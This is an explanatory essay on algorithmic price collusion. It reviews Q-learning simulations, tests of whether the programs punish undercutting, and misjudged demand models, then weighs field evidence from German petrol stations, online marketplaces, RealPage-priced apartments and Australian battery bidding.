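A pricing program trained in advance may learn to collude with its training partner, but in a real market its rival will be a different program. To test whether collusion survives this change, Eschenbaum and colleagues trained pairs of Q-learning programs in almost the same market as Calvano and colleagues had used, switched off the learning, and paired each program with one from another training run. The collusion disappeared, and prices were close to the competitive level even when the runs had differed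 only in their random choices. The programs had overfitted, meaning they had adapted too closely to their training partners to collude with other programs.

Calvano and colleagues had run a similar test with the learning left on. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the programs adapted to each other. According to Luo and colleagues, collusion in such tests re-emerges after roughly 40,000 rounds, which is about four and a half years if prices are set once an hour.

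Learning time and re-matching together are a stronger objection to applying the simulated results to real markets than either is alone. A Q-learning program learns too slowly to train in the live market, and if it trains beforehand, it can't use what it learned when it faces a program it didn't train with. The coordination objection also applies, because each pair finds its own way of keeping prices high, so programs from different pairs have no shared method to rely on.

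Collusion can sometimes survive a change of rival. When Eschenbaum and colleagues let programs see only their own last price, not the rival's, the programs learned simpler patterns, and collusion survived re-matching in some versions of the market. Rival firms could therefore make collusion more robust by designing their programs along similar lines, and the economists advise authorities to watch for coordination at the design stage. Luo and colleagues also found that Q-learning can produce programs that keep colluding with a rival chosen to do as well as possible against them.

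Re-matching should substantially lower the estimate for programs trained separately and then deployed. It matters much less for two firms whose programs have been setting prices against each other for years, because the programs have had time to adapt to each other.

### High prices without threats

Programs can also charge high prices because they have not learned that undercutting would be profitable. Calvano and colleagues later called this spurious collusion, to distinguish it from genuine collusion, which rests on punishment. The economist Xavier Lambin attributes much apparent collusion to a lack of exploration, and has shown that it can arise even in programs with no memory of past prices. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) cites work by Lambin and others in which Q-learning programs stopped colluding once they tried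 enough random prices.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe one way this can happen, which they call spontaneous coupling. Suppose the headphone shops can charge only €14 or €16, and their programs store only an estimate of what each price earns in a week. As before, each shop earns €36 if both charge €16 and €32 if both charge €14. If one charges €14 and the other €16, the cheaper shop earns €40 and the more expensive one €24.

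Suppose both programs estimate that charging €14 earns €40 a week and charging €16 earns €35. Both charge €14, earn only €32, and lower their estimate for that price each week. Their estimate for €16 stays at €35 because a program updates its estimate only for the price it has charged. Once the estimate for €14 falls below €35, both switch to €16 in the same week, without either having threatened the other. They then earn €36, more than they had estimated, so the switch seems to have been right. If one program later charges €14 at random while the other charges €16, it earns €40 and the cycle starts again.

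This works only if both shops switch together. If one moves to €16 while the other is still at €14, it earns €24 and soon goes back to €14. Conjeaud, Abel and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating*, simulated sellers that change their prices at random times. When the two sellers never changed prices at the same time, programs without memory priced at about the competitive level.

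Among programs that remembered prices, those that knew only the rival's average price since their own last change also colluded very little when the two programs changed prices at different times. But programs that could see the rival's current price kept colluding, and they still responded to price cuts in a way that looked like punishment.

Irregular timing is thus a good reason to discount spontaneous coupling in shops. It is a weaker reason in auctions, where everyone bids at once, and it gives little reason to discount collusion among online sellers that can copy each other's current prices from their websites.

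### The 2026 test of the punishment mechanism

The main evidence for genuine collusion comes from simulations in which Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price. The rival program seemed to punish the cut before both prices recovered. Arnoud den Boer and other critics have shown that the same pattern can come from strategies that include no punishment scheme and that a seller could profitably abandon. They could check every possible strategy only in a market with two prices.

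Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, examined the original market with 15 prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs for two million periods each and then switched off the learning. The average price was about 1.78, roughly two thirds of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then repeated the forced price cut. As in earlier experiments, the rival's price usually fell (in 1,013 pairs), and both programs usually went back to their previous prices (in 1,006).

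They then forced one program to raise its price to the monopoly level. The rival responded with a low price in 960 pairs, as it had after a cut. Two other economists, Epivent and Lambin, had already observed this. In theory a punishment rule may respond to any departure from the agreed price, so this test alone doesn't rule out punishment. But a human cartel would be very unlikely to start a price war because a member charged too much.

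Lopes de Moraes and De Losso next tested the recovery by following the programs from all 225 possible pairs of last-period prices. In 914 of the 1,024 pairs of programs, every starting point led to the same final prices. Prices recovered after an undercut because they would have recovered after any price change. Pairs of programs filled with random numbers also returned to their earlier prices in 70% of trials, although trained pairs did so in 99% of trials, and much faster.

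The researchers also matched each program with a scripted rival that charged a high price until the program undercut it, then switched permanently to the competitive price. Of the 2,048 programs, 77% undercut the rival within four periods and never returned to cooperation. The programs' tables were large enough to store a rule for punishing undercutting, since the researchers wrote such rules by hand and fitted them into tables of the same size.

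Finally, they calculated how much each program could have gained by changing its behaviour. Undercutting for a single period was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, much as Calvano and colleagues had reported. But the best long-run plan against the same partner would have raised a program's profit by 17.5% on average. There was only one pair in which both programs were already doing as well as they could.

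That 17.5% is far larger than the 0.2% loss that Calvano and colleagues reported. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso interpret the smaller figure as covering only a single price change, after which the program returns to its usual strategy. A plan that keeps departing from that strategy can gain much more, so a cleverer competitor could have exploited these programs more than the 0.2% suggests. The programs had missed the better plans because they had stopped experimenting.

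Re-matching produced the same result as before. With learning turned off, programs from different runs charged about 1.53 on average across 2,000 random pairings, not far above the competitive price of 1.47.

The test has limits. Five pairs trained under the original experiment's stopping rule had a smaller unexploited gain, 10.4% instead of 17.5%. The best plan also requires complete knowledge of a partner that never adapts. No real seller has that, so high prices might last a long time even though someone could in principle profit by ending them. The results are also only for Q-learning in one market. In Frick's neural-network simulations, 83% of the one-period undercuts that were unprofitable remained unprofitable when repeated for five periods, although Frick did not calculate the best long-run plan.

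Anyone who raised their estimate of the risk because Q-learning programs had apparently learned to punish should reverse much of that increase, but not the part based on the high prices themselves, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso reproduced.

### Simpler programs and wrong demand models

Bichler and colleagues found little evidence that Q-learning is important or widespread in pricing. Suppliers rarely disclose their methods, so some may still use it, but there are practical reasons to choose another algorithm. Q-learning takes a long time to train, and its table of values grows quickly as states and actions are added.

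Baek, Farias and Wu (2026) say in *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* that many firms instead use a form of static optimisation. These firms pick the most profitable price for the current period and re-estimate demand from their own records as new sales come in. Their estimates often leave out competitors' prices.

In the headphone example, a shop that raises its price by €1 loses two sales if its rival's price stays the same. But suppose the two shops' prices have always risen and fallen together. Each time one shop raised its price by €1, its rival did too, which sent one customer back, so the shop has only seen a loss of one sale per euro. It wrongly concludes that its sales equal 22 minus its price, whatever its rival charges. The best price under that formula is €16, the monopoly price.

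If the shops' prices had varied independently around €14, each would have estimated its sales as 36 minus twice its price and charged €14. If a €1 rise at one shop went with an average rise of 50 cents at the other, both would settle at €14.80. Neither shop needs to remember the other's behaviour or make threats for this to happen. Each keeps some customers after raising its price because its rival's price tends to rise too, and it mistakes this for customer loyalty.

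Prices can start moving together by accident. If two shops both begin by trying prices around €12 and find that they should charge more, they raise their prices over the same weeks. Because the prices rose together, customers look less sensitive to price in the shops' records, and the shops raise prices further. Baek and colleagues prove that in their model prices end up above the competitive level whenever all firms begin with similar prices on the same side of it. With two firms, at least a quarter of the possible starting points guarantee this. If the firms start at the same average price, below the competitive level, and vary it very little, their prices eventually approach the monopoly price.

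They also simulated 801 rental homes in Boston, using estimates of how real tenants choose. Rents rose above the competitive benchmark from most starting points. After an initial period of random prices, most of the increase came within 50 rounds of repricing, which would take about a year if landlords repriced weekly. The researchers set the benchmark by assuming that Boston's actual rents were competitive, so the simulation can't show whether those rents are too high.

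Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, reach a more reassuring conclusion about much the same kind of program. They find that prices return to the competitive level if sellers never stop experimenting with small random price changes, because independent changes reveal how customers respond. If sellers gradually stop experimenting, prices can settle anywhere within a range. In the simulations, prices often ended near the collusive level when both sellers reduced their experiments at the same rate, but clustered around the competitive level when one kept experimenting much more than the other.

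They also argue that sellers wouldn't ignore competitors' prices for long. In their model, a seller that takes those prices into account earns more than one that doesn't, so each has a reason to switch. Once all have switched, prices are competitive. They regard high prices among sellers that ignore each other as a failure to learn rather than collusion.

Both papers attribute the problem to prices that move together with too little independent variation. They differ on how long real firms would let it continue, which depends on facts neither paper measures. Random price changes cost money, and commercial software often tracks only rivals' offers of the identical product, as Klein noted. A manager whose shop's weekly earnings have risen from €32 to €36 may also see no reason to question the demand estimate.

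These results make it more likely that independent programs are overcharging customers somewhere, though Wu and Zeevi's work limits how much more likely. The mechanism doesn't require years of training or advanced software, and Baek and colleagues say many firms already use programs of this type.

### Two estimates instead of one

The evidence makes it less likely that independent programs have learned to punish undercutting in some real market, but more likely that they are keeping prices high by mistake, so it helps to estimate the two risks separately.

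Suppose, for illustration, that someone put the first risk at 40% and had never considered the second. After reading this research, they might put the first at 25% and the second at 30%. If the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them is real is 1 − (0.75 × 0.70), or 47.5%. That person should now be less worried about collusion in Harrington's sense but slightly more worried that independent pricing programs are harming customers.

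The second kind of overpricing should be easier to end. A shop that charges €16 because it has misread its customers would earn more by undercutting, and a rival that ignores its prices won't deliberately retaliate. The shop might find this out through better software or a curious manager.

Tests for punishment would also miss it. If one program were forced to cut its price, the other would not punish the cut, because it doesn't look at its rival's prices. Finding no punishment is therefore evidence against the first risk but almost no evidence about the second. A regret audit with a good estimate of costs would catch both kinds.

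## Evidence from petrol stations and online shops

Economists have found real markets in which prices rose after firms adopted pricing software, so some field evidence exists. In the best-known case, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition: Empirical Evidence from the German Retail Gasoline Market* (Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu, 2024) found that petrol stations' margins rose after they adopted such software, but only if they had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. Collusion between the programs is one of several possible explanations for this pattern.

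### How the German study worked

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change within a minute to a government body, which passes the prices on to websites and phone apps. Officials introduced the rule because they were worried about tacit collusion. The rule also gave economists a nearly complete record of prices. In a January 2021 draft of their article, Assad and colleagues used prices from 16,027 stations between January 2016 and December 2018. They calculated each station's margin by subtracting taxes and the regional wholesale price from the pump price. The average margin was 8.3 cents a litre, on a price of €1.36.

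The record doesn't show which stations used pricing software, and Assad, Clark and colleagues (2022) note in *Identifying Algorithmic Pricing Technology Adoption in Retail Gasoline Markets* that such information is rarely available. Trade publications reported that the software became widely available in Germany in 2017, so the economists looked for stations whose behaviour changed abruptly around then. They ran structural break tests on how often a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival's change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these three measures shifted within four weeks of each other.

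By this test, 3,323 stations (21%) had adopted pricing algorithms. Stations with a break in the number of price changes went from about six changes a day to nine. Those with a break in reaction time went from reacting in 64 minutes to reacting in 54, which is still slow for a computer.

The four economists later revised the test. In a competition-law magazine, two of them, Clark and Ershov (2023), summarised the version accepted for publication. It used four behaviours, dropping the size of price changes and adding how strongly a station's prices responded to crude oil price shocks and to local weather. About 20% of stations still qualified.

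Some of these stations may never have bought any software. If a station's three behaviours each changed once in three years, for unrelated reasons and in random weeks, there would still be a 15% chance that at least two of the changes fell within four weeks of each other. But random changes would be spread over the three years, and more than half of the adoption dates in the 2021 draft fell in the spring or summer of 2017. Something changed at many stations then, and new software is a plausible cause.

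### Separating the software from the station

Stations that adopt pricing software may differ from those that don't. A manager who buys it may be better at the job in other ways, or may be responding to a new competitor. Either could change the station's margin even if the software had no effect.

Assad and colleagues dealt with this by using brand headquarters' decisions. A brand such as Aral or Shell can train staff and subsidise equipment, which leads its stations to adopt for reasons unrelated to local conditions. The economists could not observe these decisions either, so they used the share of the brand's other stations that had already adopted. In the 2021 draft, a station was about 6.5 percentage points more likely to adopt when that share was ten points higher. The economists then measured how margins moved with the part of adoption that the share predicted.

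The result depends heavily on this step. Without it, adoption seemed to make almost no difference to margins. The step could mislead, because a headquarters that promotes new software might also tell its stations to charge more at the same time. But that would have raised margins at the brand's isolated stations too, and their average margins did not rise significantly. As a check, the economists also replaced the brand's share with that of an unrelated brand, and the effect disappeared, as it should.

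The comparison with isolated stations also helps to rule out an innocent explanation. Software might raise margins by predicting demand better or by following wholesale prices more closely, but a station with no rivals would benefit from that as much as any other. In the 2021 draft, adopters with a competitor in the same postcode increased their average margin by 0.9 cents a litre, or about 11%. Adopters alone in their postcode had no significant change in average margin, and their highest prices fell by 1.2 cents.

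Some of the stations counted as alone in their postcode could have a rival just across the boundary, since the average German station is only 1.4 kilometres from its nearest competitor. The results held up when the economists instead defined a market as a circle with a radius of one kilometre.

The most telling comparison was between postcodes with exactly two stations. The average margin in the postcode did not change when one station adopted algorithmic pricing, but it rose by 3.2 cents per litre, or 38%, when both did. The pump price then rose by 4 cents per litre, so a driver filling a 50-litre tank would have paid about €2 more, on a bill of roughly €68.

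### Which figure to use

People quote the study with different numbers, because the estimates changed from version to version.

| Version | Rise in margin for the average adopter | Rise where every station in a small market adopted |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 draft | 12% | nearly 30% |
| Later 2020 draft | 9% | 28% |
| January 2021 draft | 9% | 38% |
| Clark and Ershov, June 2023 | 15% | almost 40% |
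| Ershov's webinar, July 2024 | not given | 30% |

In the drafts, a small market has two stations, but the last two rows also include markets with three. The abstract of the published article gives no percentages, and its authors' two summaries give different figures, so "30 to 40%" is about as precise as an estimate should be.

Part of the variation comes from how the economists measured margins. In July 2020 they measured the margin above the price of crude oil, and an increase of 3.4 cents came to about 30%. Six months later they measured it above the wholesale price of petrol, which gives a smaller margin, so a similar increase of 3.2 cents came to 38%.

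The uncertainty within a single version is larger than the differences between versions. The standard error in the 2021 draft implies a 95% confidence interval of about 0.8 to 5.6 cents, or 10 to 66%, so an increase is well supported but its size is uncertain. The interval is wide because only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 postcodes with two stations had two adopters by the end of 2018.

### Why the delay looked like learning

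Margins didn't jump when the second station adopted algorithmic pricing. The 2021 draft reports the change in three stages, and the ranges in the last column are based on its standard errors.

| Time since both stations adopted | Change in margin (cents per litre) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 0.6 | −0.2 to 1.4 |
| 7 to 12 months | 1.2 | about 0 to 2.4 |
| More than 12 months | 3.9 | 0.4 to 7.4 |

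Assad and colleagues interpreted the delay as a sign that the programs were learning to collude. In the simulations by Calvano and colleagues, profits barely moved for the first 500,000 periods, which would be at least a year if each period lasted a few minutes. The economists thought that programs that had merely failed to learn how to compete would have charged high prices from the start and perhaps lowered them later.

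Assad and colleagues also found that where both stations had adopted pricing programs, a station was 18 percentage points more likely to cut its price within five minutes of a rival's cut. There was no such change in how stations responded to price increases. The more expensive of the two stations also became less likely to undercut the cheaper one, which it had previously done on about one day in ten. They concluded that the programs had learned from each other that undercutting is unprofitable.

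This is a reasonable reading, and *Algorithmic collusion*, a critical review from 2021, also says the delay makes learning a likely part of the explanation. But the review classes the study as only a "weak positive", and each piece of evidence for learning has problems.

The delay is uncertain. The three confidence intervals overlap, so margins may have climbed steadily from the first month. The estimates for undercutting are even less precise. After a year, the estimated fall was 21 percentage points from a starting level of about 10%, which can't be literally true because the level can't drop below zero.

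A slow rise in prices doesn't point specifically to programs, either. Assad and colleagues mention that cartels in vitamins and in Canadian bread also took a long time to raise their prices, as did Australian petrol retailers, and people made the decisions in all these cases. Programs that fail to compete also don't have to start with high prices. In the simulations by Baek and colleagues, sellers that misjudged demand raised their prices gradually, over about 50 rounds of repricing.

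The timing doesn't fit Q-learning very well. A program that reconsidered its price every five minutes would make about 105,000 decisions in a year. That is roughly a tenth of what Q-learning programs needed in simulations, although it would have been enough for some of the faster programs Frick tested. A program trained in advance could need less time, but that would make the delay harder to explain.

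The rapid response to price cuts comes partly from how the economists identified adopters. One of their three tests was whether a station had begun to react faster to its rivals, so stations selected this way would be expected to react faster. The test can't explain why they reacted faster only to cuts. A program with a rule to match any cut and ignore any increase would produce that pattern without any learning.

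### What else could have raised the margins

Even the type of software is unknown. The Danish company a2i Systems made the best-documented product, which gathered data on prices, sales and traffic, used a neural network to predict results, and then set a price. According to the 2021 draft, a2i's published description does not mention experimenting with prices. The description seemed closer to passive learning, in which a program observes how rivals have behaved and adjusts. Theory suggests that such programs cannot reach a collusive outcome if they maximise only current profit.

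German stations may not have used this product at all. A trade magazine reported in December 2017 that a2i's software was available to them, but the company told the economists that it had never been active in Germany. Other suppliers published even less about their methods. In their 2023 summary, Clark and Ershov wrote that many such programs use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. They drew on the suppliers' promotional material, which is weak evidence of how a program works.

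A shared supplier could also explain the higher margins. If both stations in a postcode bought the same program, its supplier could have coordinated their prices, or the program could have responded to the same data in the same way. Either would also produce higher margins only where both stations had adopted algorithmic pricing. Assad and colleagues acknowledged this possibility but could not test it, because they didn't know which supplier each station used.

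A fixed matching rule could have had a similar effect. Shell introduced one in Germany in 2015, before the period of the study, when it promised its loyalty-card holders that each of its stations would match, within 30 minutes, the lowest price among the ten nearest stations. Research cited in the 2021 draft found that average petrol prices then quickly went up. A rival has little reason to cut its price if Shell will match the cut almost at once. Assad and colleagues' main findings did not change when they excluded markets with Shell stations, so Shell's promise did not cause their result. But other stations could have programmed similar rules into their new software.

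The study also has no sales data, so nobody can use it to run a regret audit or work out the competitive price. Assad and colleagues compared adopters' margins with those in markets where nobody had adopted, which shows that margins rose but not how far above the competitive level they ended. Prices could already have been above that level in 2016, as officials had suspected when they introduced the reporting rule.

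The economists wrote in their drafts that they knew of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any software company or petrol brand. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a report on the dangers of interacting AI systems, quotes the 2020 figures and says they "strongly suggest" that the algorithms adapted their strategies to collude. That claim goes beyond the economists' evidence, which could not show whether the programs were able to learn such a strategy.

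No independent replication of the study is known, although the price data are public. Its successive drafts are a partial substitute, because the economists changed the tests for adoption of pricing software, the measure of margins and the range of markets between 2020 and 2023. In every version, margins rose where all the stations in a small market had adopted the software. But outsiders have yet to check the study's weakest step, inferring from prices alone which stations used it.

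### Fast sellers and slow sellers

Studies of online shops have a similar problem, but economists in some of them know more about how the software behaves. For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) frequently collected prices from online retailers that sell medicines. Some retailers changed their prices more often than others and responded automatically to rivals' price changes. Brown and MacKay then built a model in which firms differ in how often they can change prices and choose pricing rules that depend on their rivals' prices.

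They found that simple rules can raise prices even when every firm is competing. In the headphone example, suppose shop A can change its price only once a week, while shop B has a program that reacts immediately. Shop A knows how B's program works and picks the price that earns A the most.

| Shop B's rule | A's price | B's price | A's weekly profit | B's weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (both choose at the same time) | €14 | €14 | €32 | €32 |
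| Choose the most profitable reply to A's price | €14.29 | €14.07 | €32.14 | €33.15 |
| Always charge 50 cents less than A | €15.75 | €15.25 | €33.06 | €38.06 |
| Always match A | €16 | €16 | €36 | €36 |

If shop B always matches shop A's price, A gains or loses hardly any customers to B by changing it, so A does best by charging €16, the monopoly price. Shop B does even better by always undercutting A by 50 cents, which earns it €38.06. Both shops then charge well over €14, although the rule looks like fierce competition to a shopper because B is always cheaper.

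None of this requires an agreement or a program that learns, but Shop B has to stick to its rule. If A charged €16 for a week and B were free to choose any price, B would earn more by charging €14.50 than by matching A's price. Software makes it easier to keep to a rule because nobody has to decide again each time.

*Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022), a later article that MacKay co-wrote on the legal side, treats these price increases as a separate kind of harm that can occur even without collusion. That is right on Harrington's definition, since shop B isn't punishing anyone. Its program would react to a price of €15 in the same way whether A had just raised or lowered its price.

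Assad and colleagues checked whether this mechanism could explain the German results. Brown and MacKay's model predicts that prices rise most when one firm has much faster technology than the other, so a station without software should have earned a higher margin when its rival adopted it. Its margin did not change significantly. Assad and colleagues concluded that the model fits some markets, such as cold medicine, but not German petrol. Their test is evidence against a speed advantage as the cause, but it is less informative about two stations that both start to follow matching rules.

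### Price cycles on Amazon and Bol.com

On Amazon and similar marketplaces, many sellers sell the same product and compete to have their offer shown to shoppers first. Repricing software lets a seller automatically undercut the lowest price. Two such programs will drive the price down until one reaches the lowest price its owner allows.

In *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, Musolff identified settings that sellers use to escape this undercutting by making their software raise its price from time to time. The rival's program, still set to undercut by a small amount, follows the price up and starts undercutting again from a higher level. Lee describes the patterns Musolff found as consistent with tacit collusion.

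Whether customers pay more than under competition depends on the programs' settings. Suppose the headphone shops' programs undercut each other in steps of 25 cents, spend the same time at each price, and jump back to €16 when they reach a lower limit. If the limit is €12, the average price over the cycle is €14, the same as under competition. If the limit is €13, the average is €14.50. An economist who noticed only that prices were cycling could not tell whether customers were paying more.

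People designed these strategies. A seller who sets a program to raise the price at 3 a.m. may well hope that a rival's program will follow. Musolff's work is therefore good evidence for the route that Ezrachi and Stucke thought most likely, in which managers program software to encourage higher prices, but it is not evidence that software discovers the strategy by itself.

The study of Bol.com is harder to classify because the price cycles that made Wieting and Sapi suspect collusion are consistent with learned collusion, rules that sellers wrote, and ordinary undercutting like that in Klein's competitive benchmark. They first released the study, *Algorithms in the Marketplace*, in 2021, and a version with Philip Hanspach as a third author appeared in an economics journal in 2024.

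Data from Amazon are also consistent with lower prices in markets where pricing algorithms are common and shoppers find it hard to compare offers. It would therefore be too strong to claim that pricing algorithms generally raise prices, even on Amazon alone.

### Why economists call the evidence both substantial and scarce

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how much evidence there is. Lee writes that the evidence that algorithmic pricing raises prices in practice is "now substantial", and cites the German study, Brown and MacKay, and Musolff. Eschenbaum (2026), in *Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition*, treats it as scarce. The paper names only the German study, a study of American rents, and Eschenbaum's own work on electricity as empirical tests of how adopting algorithms changes the way firms compete.

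Lee and Eschenbaum use different criteria. Lee counts every study that finds prices rise when firms use pricing software, whatever caused the increase. Eschenbaum asks whether the software changes firms' conduct, and sets the work on online shops apart because repricing software only adjusts an existing price in response to rivals. Lee fairly describes the evidence on prices in particular markets, while Eschenbaum fairly describes the evidence on collusion. If only independent programs that had learned to collude counted, the German study would be the only serious candidate, and it does not establish whether the programs were independent or how they learned.

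The earlier estimate of the detection probability had three steps. Economists studying German petrol have completed the first, finding adequate data, and nearly completed the second, showing that prices are too high. They are still far from the third, agreeing that independent programs had learned to collude. So the absence of a recognised case does not mean that economists looked at real markets and found nothing unusual.

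How much the German result should raise an estimate of the risk depends mainly on how likely it is that learned collusion caused it. The person who put the risk of learned reward-punishment strategies at 25% after reading the simulations might be 80% sure that software raised German margins. If it did, they might think there is a 15% chance that the cause was independent programs that had learned such a strategy. The chance that German petrol is a real case is then 12% (0.80 × 0.15). If that is independent of the risk elsewhere, the overall estimate rises from 25% to 34%.

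| Chance that learning was the cause, if software raised margins | Overall estimate if 80% sure that software raised margins | Overall estimate if 95% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 29% |
| 15% | 34% | 36% |
| 50% | 55% | 61% |

These inputs are only illustrative, but they show that more research would help most by finding out why margins rose, which could change the estimate a great deal. More price data won't reveal the reason, and becoming almost certain that software raised margins would barely change the estimate.

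Clark and Ershov recommended that competition authorities conduct a census of petrol stations' software to find out whether neighbouring stations use the same program. For the German study, an authority could start with about 200 stations, because both stations were adopters in only about 100 of the two-station postcodes. Old invoices would show which stations bought any software in 2017 and whether both stations in each postcode bought it from the same company.

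## Evidence from shared pricing software

Economists studying German petrol stations could not tell whether neighbouring stations had bought the same program. In American rental housing and Australian electricity, economists have identified the software supplier of many firms. In both markets, they found signs that rivals with the same supplier set prices as if they took each other's profits into account. A shared supplier can lead to such pricing without any program learning to collude.

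### How one supplier can raise prices for several rivals

Suppose both headphone shops buy pricing software from the same company and send it their sales records. Shop A's own records show that it loses two sales a week when it raises its price by €1, but not where those customers went. The company has both shops' records and can see that one of those two customers went to shop B. If both shops raised their prices by €1, each would lose only one sale a week.

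The program recommends €14 if it uses the figure of two sales lost per shop from a €1 rise, and €16 if it uses the figure of one. A supplier can also choose a price in between by giving the rival's profit some weight when it calculates each shop's price.

| Weight on the rival's profit | Price at both shops | Weekly profit per shop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (each shop counts only its own) | €14 | €32 |
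| 0.5 | €14.80 | €34.56 |
| 1 (both count equally) | €16 | €36 |

At €16, either shop could still earn more by ignoring the recommendation and charging €14.50. The program includes no threat to deter this, so the supplier needs customers who usually accept its recommendations. *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* (Calder-Wang and Kim, 2026) describes a RealPage screen that gives property managers two choices, "Accept Rates" or "Review Rates". Managers reportedly accept 80 to 90% of the recommended rents. RealPage points out that customers are free to change or ignore the recommendations, and a high acceptance rate could simply mean that the recommendations are good.

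A supplier of pricing software might not want to recommend high prices, which Harrington has argued would put customers off. If shop A alone bought a program that recommended €16, shop B would undercut it, and A's profit would fall from €32 to €27. But the supplier could recommend €14 to a single customer and €16 once both shops had signed up. Calder-Wang and Kim suggest that a supplier might keep customers this way, because customers would earn more from the software as more of their rivals joined.

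Pooled data can also improve pricing without coordination. Software with access to many landlords' records can detect falling demand sooner than any one landlord could, and recommend lower rents. Economists therefore have to distinguish better pricing from coordination before they can blame the software for high prices.

### Rents in American apartment buildings

Calder-Wang and Kim combined annual rents and occupancy rates in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019 with their own list of which management companies used which pricing program. They compiled the list from a conference survey, suppliers' announcements and companies' social media pages. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings with 7.2 million flats. Managers used pricing software for about a quarter of the buildings and a third of the flats, and all 20 of the largest management companies had adopted it. Until 2017, RealPage's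 YieldStar and a competitor, Lease Rent Options (LRO), dominated the market. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017.

During the recession of 2008 to 2010, buildings with the software charged lower rents than similar buildings without it and had fewer empty flats. In the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged more and had more empty flats. The recession result is good evidence that the software helped landlords respond to the market, since landlords who were only coordinating would have kept rents up. The recovery result could be explained by either better responses to the market or coordination.

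Calder-Wang and Kim then compared neighbourhoods and found that where more buildings used the same program, its users charged higher rents and had more empty flats. Rents and occupancy should move in the same direction if the program helps landlords respond better to demand, or if some neighbourhoods are more popular than others. Coordination would produce the pattern they found, but higher costs in those neighbourhoods could too.

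To deal with costs, they used a conduct test, which compares whether prices fit better with firms maximising their own profits or their joint profits. Suppose an economist sees headphones selling for €16 in two towns but doesn't know what they cost the shops. In the first town, customers switch between shops as in the original example. In the second, the shops are further apart, so a shop that raises its price by €1 loses 1.5 sales and its rival gains only half a customer.

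| Assumption | Cost implied in the first town | Cost implied in the second town |
|---|---|---|
| Each shop maximises its own profit | €13 | €12 |
| The shops maximise their joint profit | €10 | €10 |

The distance between the shops shouldn't affect what the shops pay for a pair of headphones. The first assumption implies that it does, so joint profit is the better explanation.

Calder-Wang and Kim did this for apartments in ten cities, after estimating how renters choose between buildings. For 2009 to 2017, a model in which YieldStar users maximized their joint profit fit the data better than a model in which they competed. The same was true of LRO users, tested separately. The test statistics were 2.93 and 2.67, both above the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. For 2018 and 2019, the test could not distinguish competition from full coordination among all customers of the merged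 company, possibly because RealPage had kept the two programs separate.

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected flat in 2019. Across 4.2 million flats that is about $1.26 billion a year, which doesn't match the $1.5 billion given in the paper. The $25 is the difference in rent between the model's two assumptions, not an observed increase. It could be too low, because landlords without the software would probably raise their rents too.

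The effect may be modest because the software's users still face a lot of competition. According to the model, 79% of households that leave one of the buildings in the data choose a rental outside the data. The economists Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol offer another explanation in an article on PYMNTS, a business news site. Most apartment buildings are nearly full, so a landlord has little room for tenants whom a rival's rent increase drives away. The two landlords therefore compete only weakly to begin with and gain less by coordinating.

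The conduct test picks the better of two models, and both could be wrong. It also can't show how the coordination came about. Calder-Wang and Kim mention several possibilities, including code that maximises joint profit, programs that learned to collude, and programs that misjudge demand because they ignore competitors. Someone would need to see the code to decide between them. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) are trying to measure how much of RealPage's effect on rents comes from collusion and how much from better information. Pooled data can change rents even if every landlord maximises only its own profit.

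### Bids from Australian batteries

Eschenbaum applied a conduct test to large batteries on Australia's electricity grid. These batteries mostly charge during the day, when solar power is plentiful, and sell in the evening. Every five minutes, the market operator accepts the cheapest offers that meet demand, and every accepted seller in a region receives the price of the most expensive accepted offer. A battery owner can raise this price by asking too much for some of its capacity, so that the operator has to accept a more expensive offer from another seller.

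Most battery owners leave the bidding to software. Eschenbaum used public sources to identify the software supplier for 42 of 52 batteries between April 2025 and February 2026. Two programs, Tesla's Autobidder and Fluence's Mosaic, ran about two thirds of the capacity whose software supplier was known.

Bids from batteries with the same supplier tended to move together. After the operator began publishing how much energy each region's batteries held, bids to sell energy from same-supplier batteries in the same region became more closely aligned, relative to bids from those in different regions. Two copies of a program will react alike to the same information even if each is designed to benefit only its owner, so this isn't evidence of coordination.

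The conduct test looks for profits that an owner passed up. Suppose an owner could earn another A$40 by selling 2 megawatt-hours (MWh) more, after allowing for what that energy would be worth later in the evening. The extra supply would lower the price by A$2 per MWh, so a competitor's battery selling 25 MWh would lose A$50. An owner who cares only about its own profit would make the sale, but a program that gives the competitor's profit a weight above 0.8 would not, and this includes a program that counts both owners' profits equally.

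Eschenbaum recalculated the market's results for 49,481 such changes to real bids, using software that closely reproduces the operator's calculation. The batteries often did not make profitable evening sales that would have reduced the profits of other owners whose batteries used the same supplier. The estimated weight on those owners' profits was above 0.75, and mostly 1, when the supplier ran between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity offered near the market price. Below 30%, the test had enough data to detect an effect that large but found none. Above 70%, there were too few cases with more than one owner to test for it.

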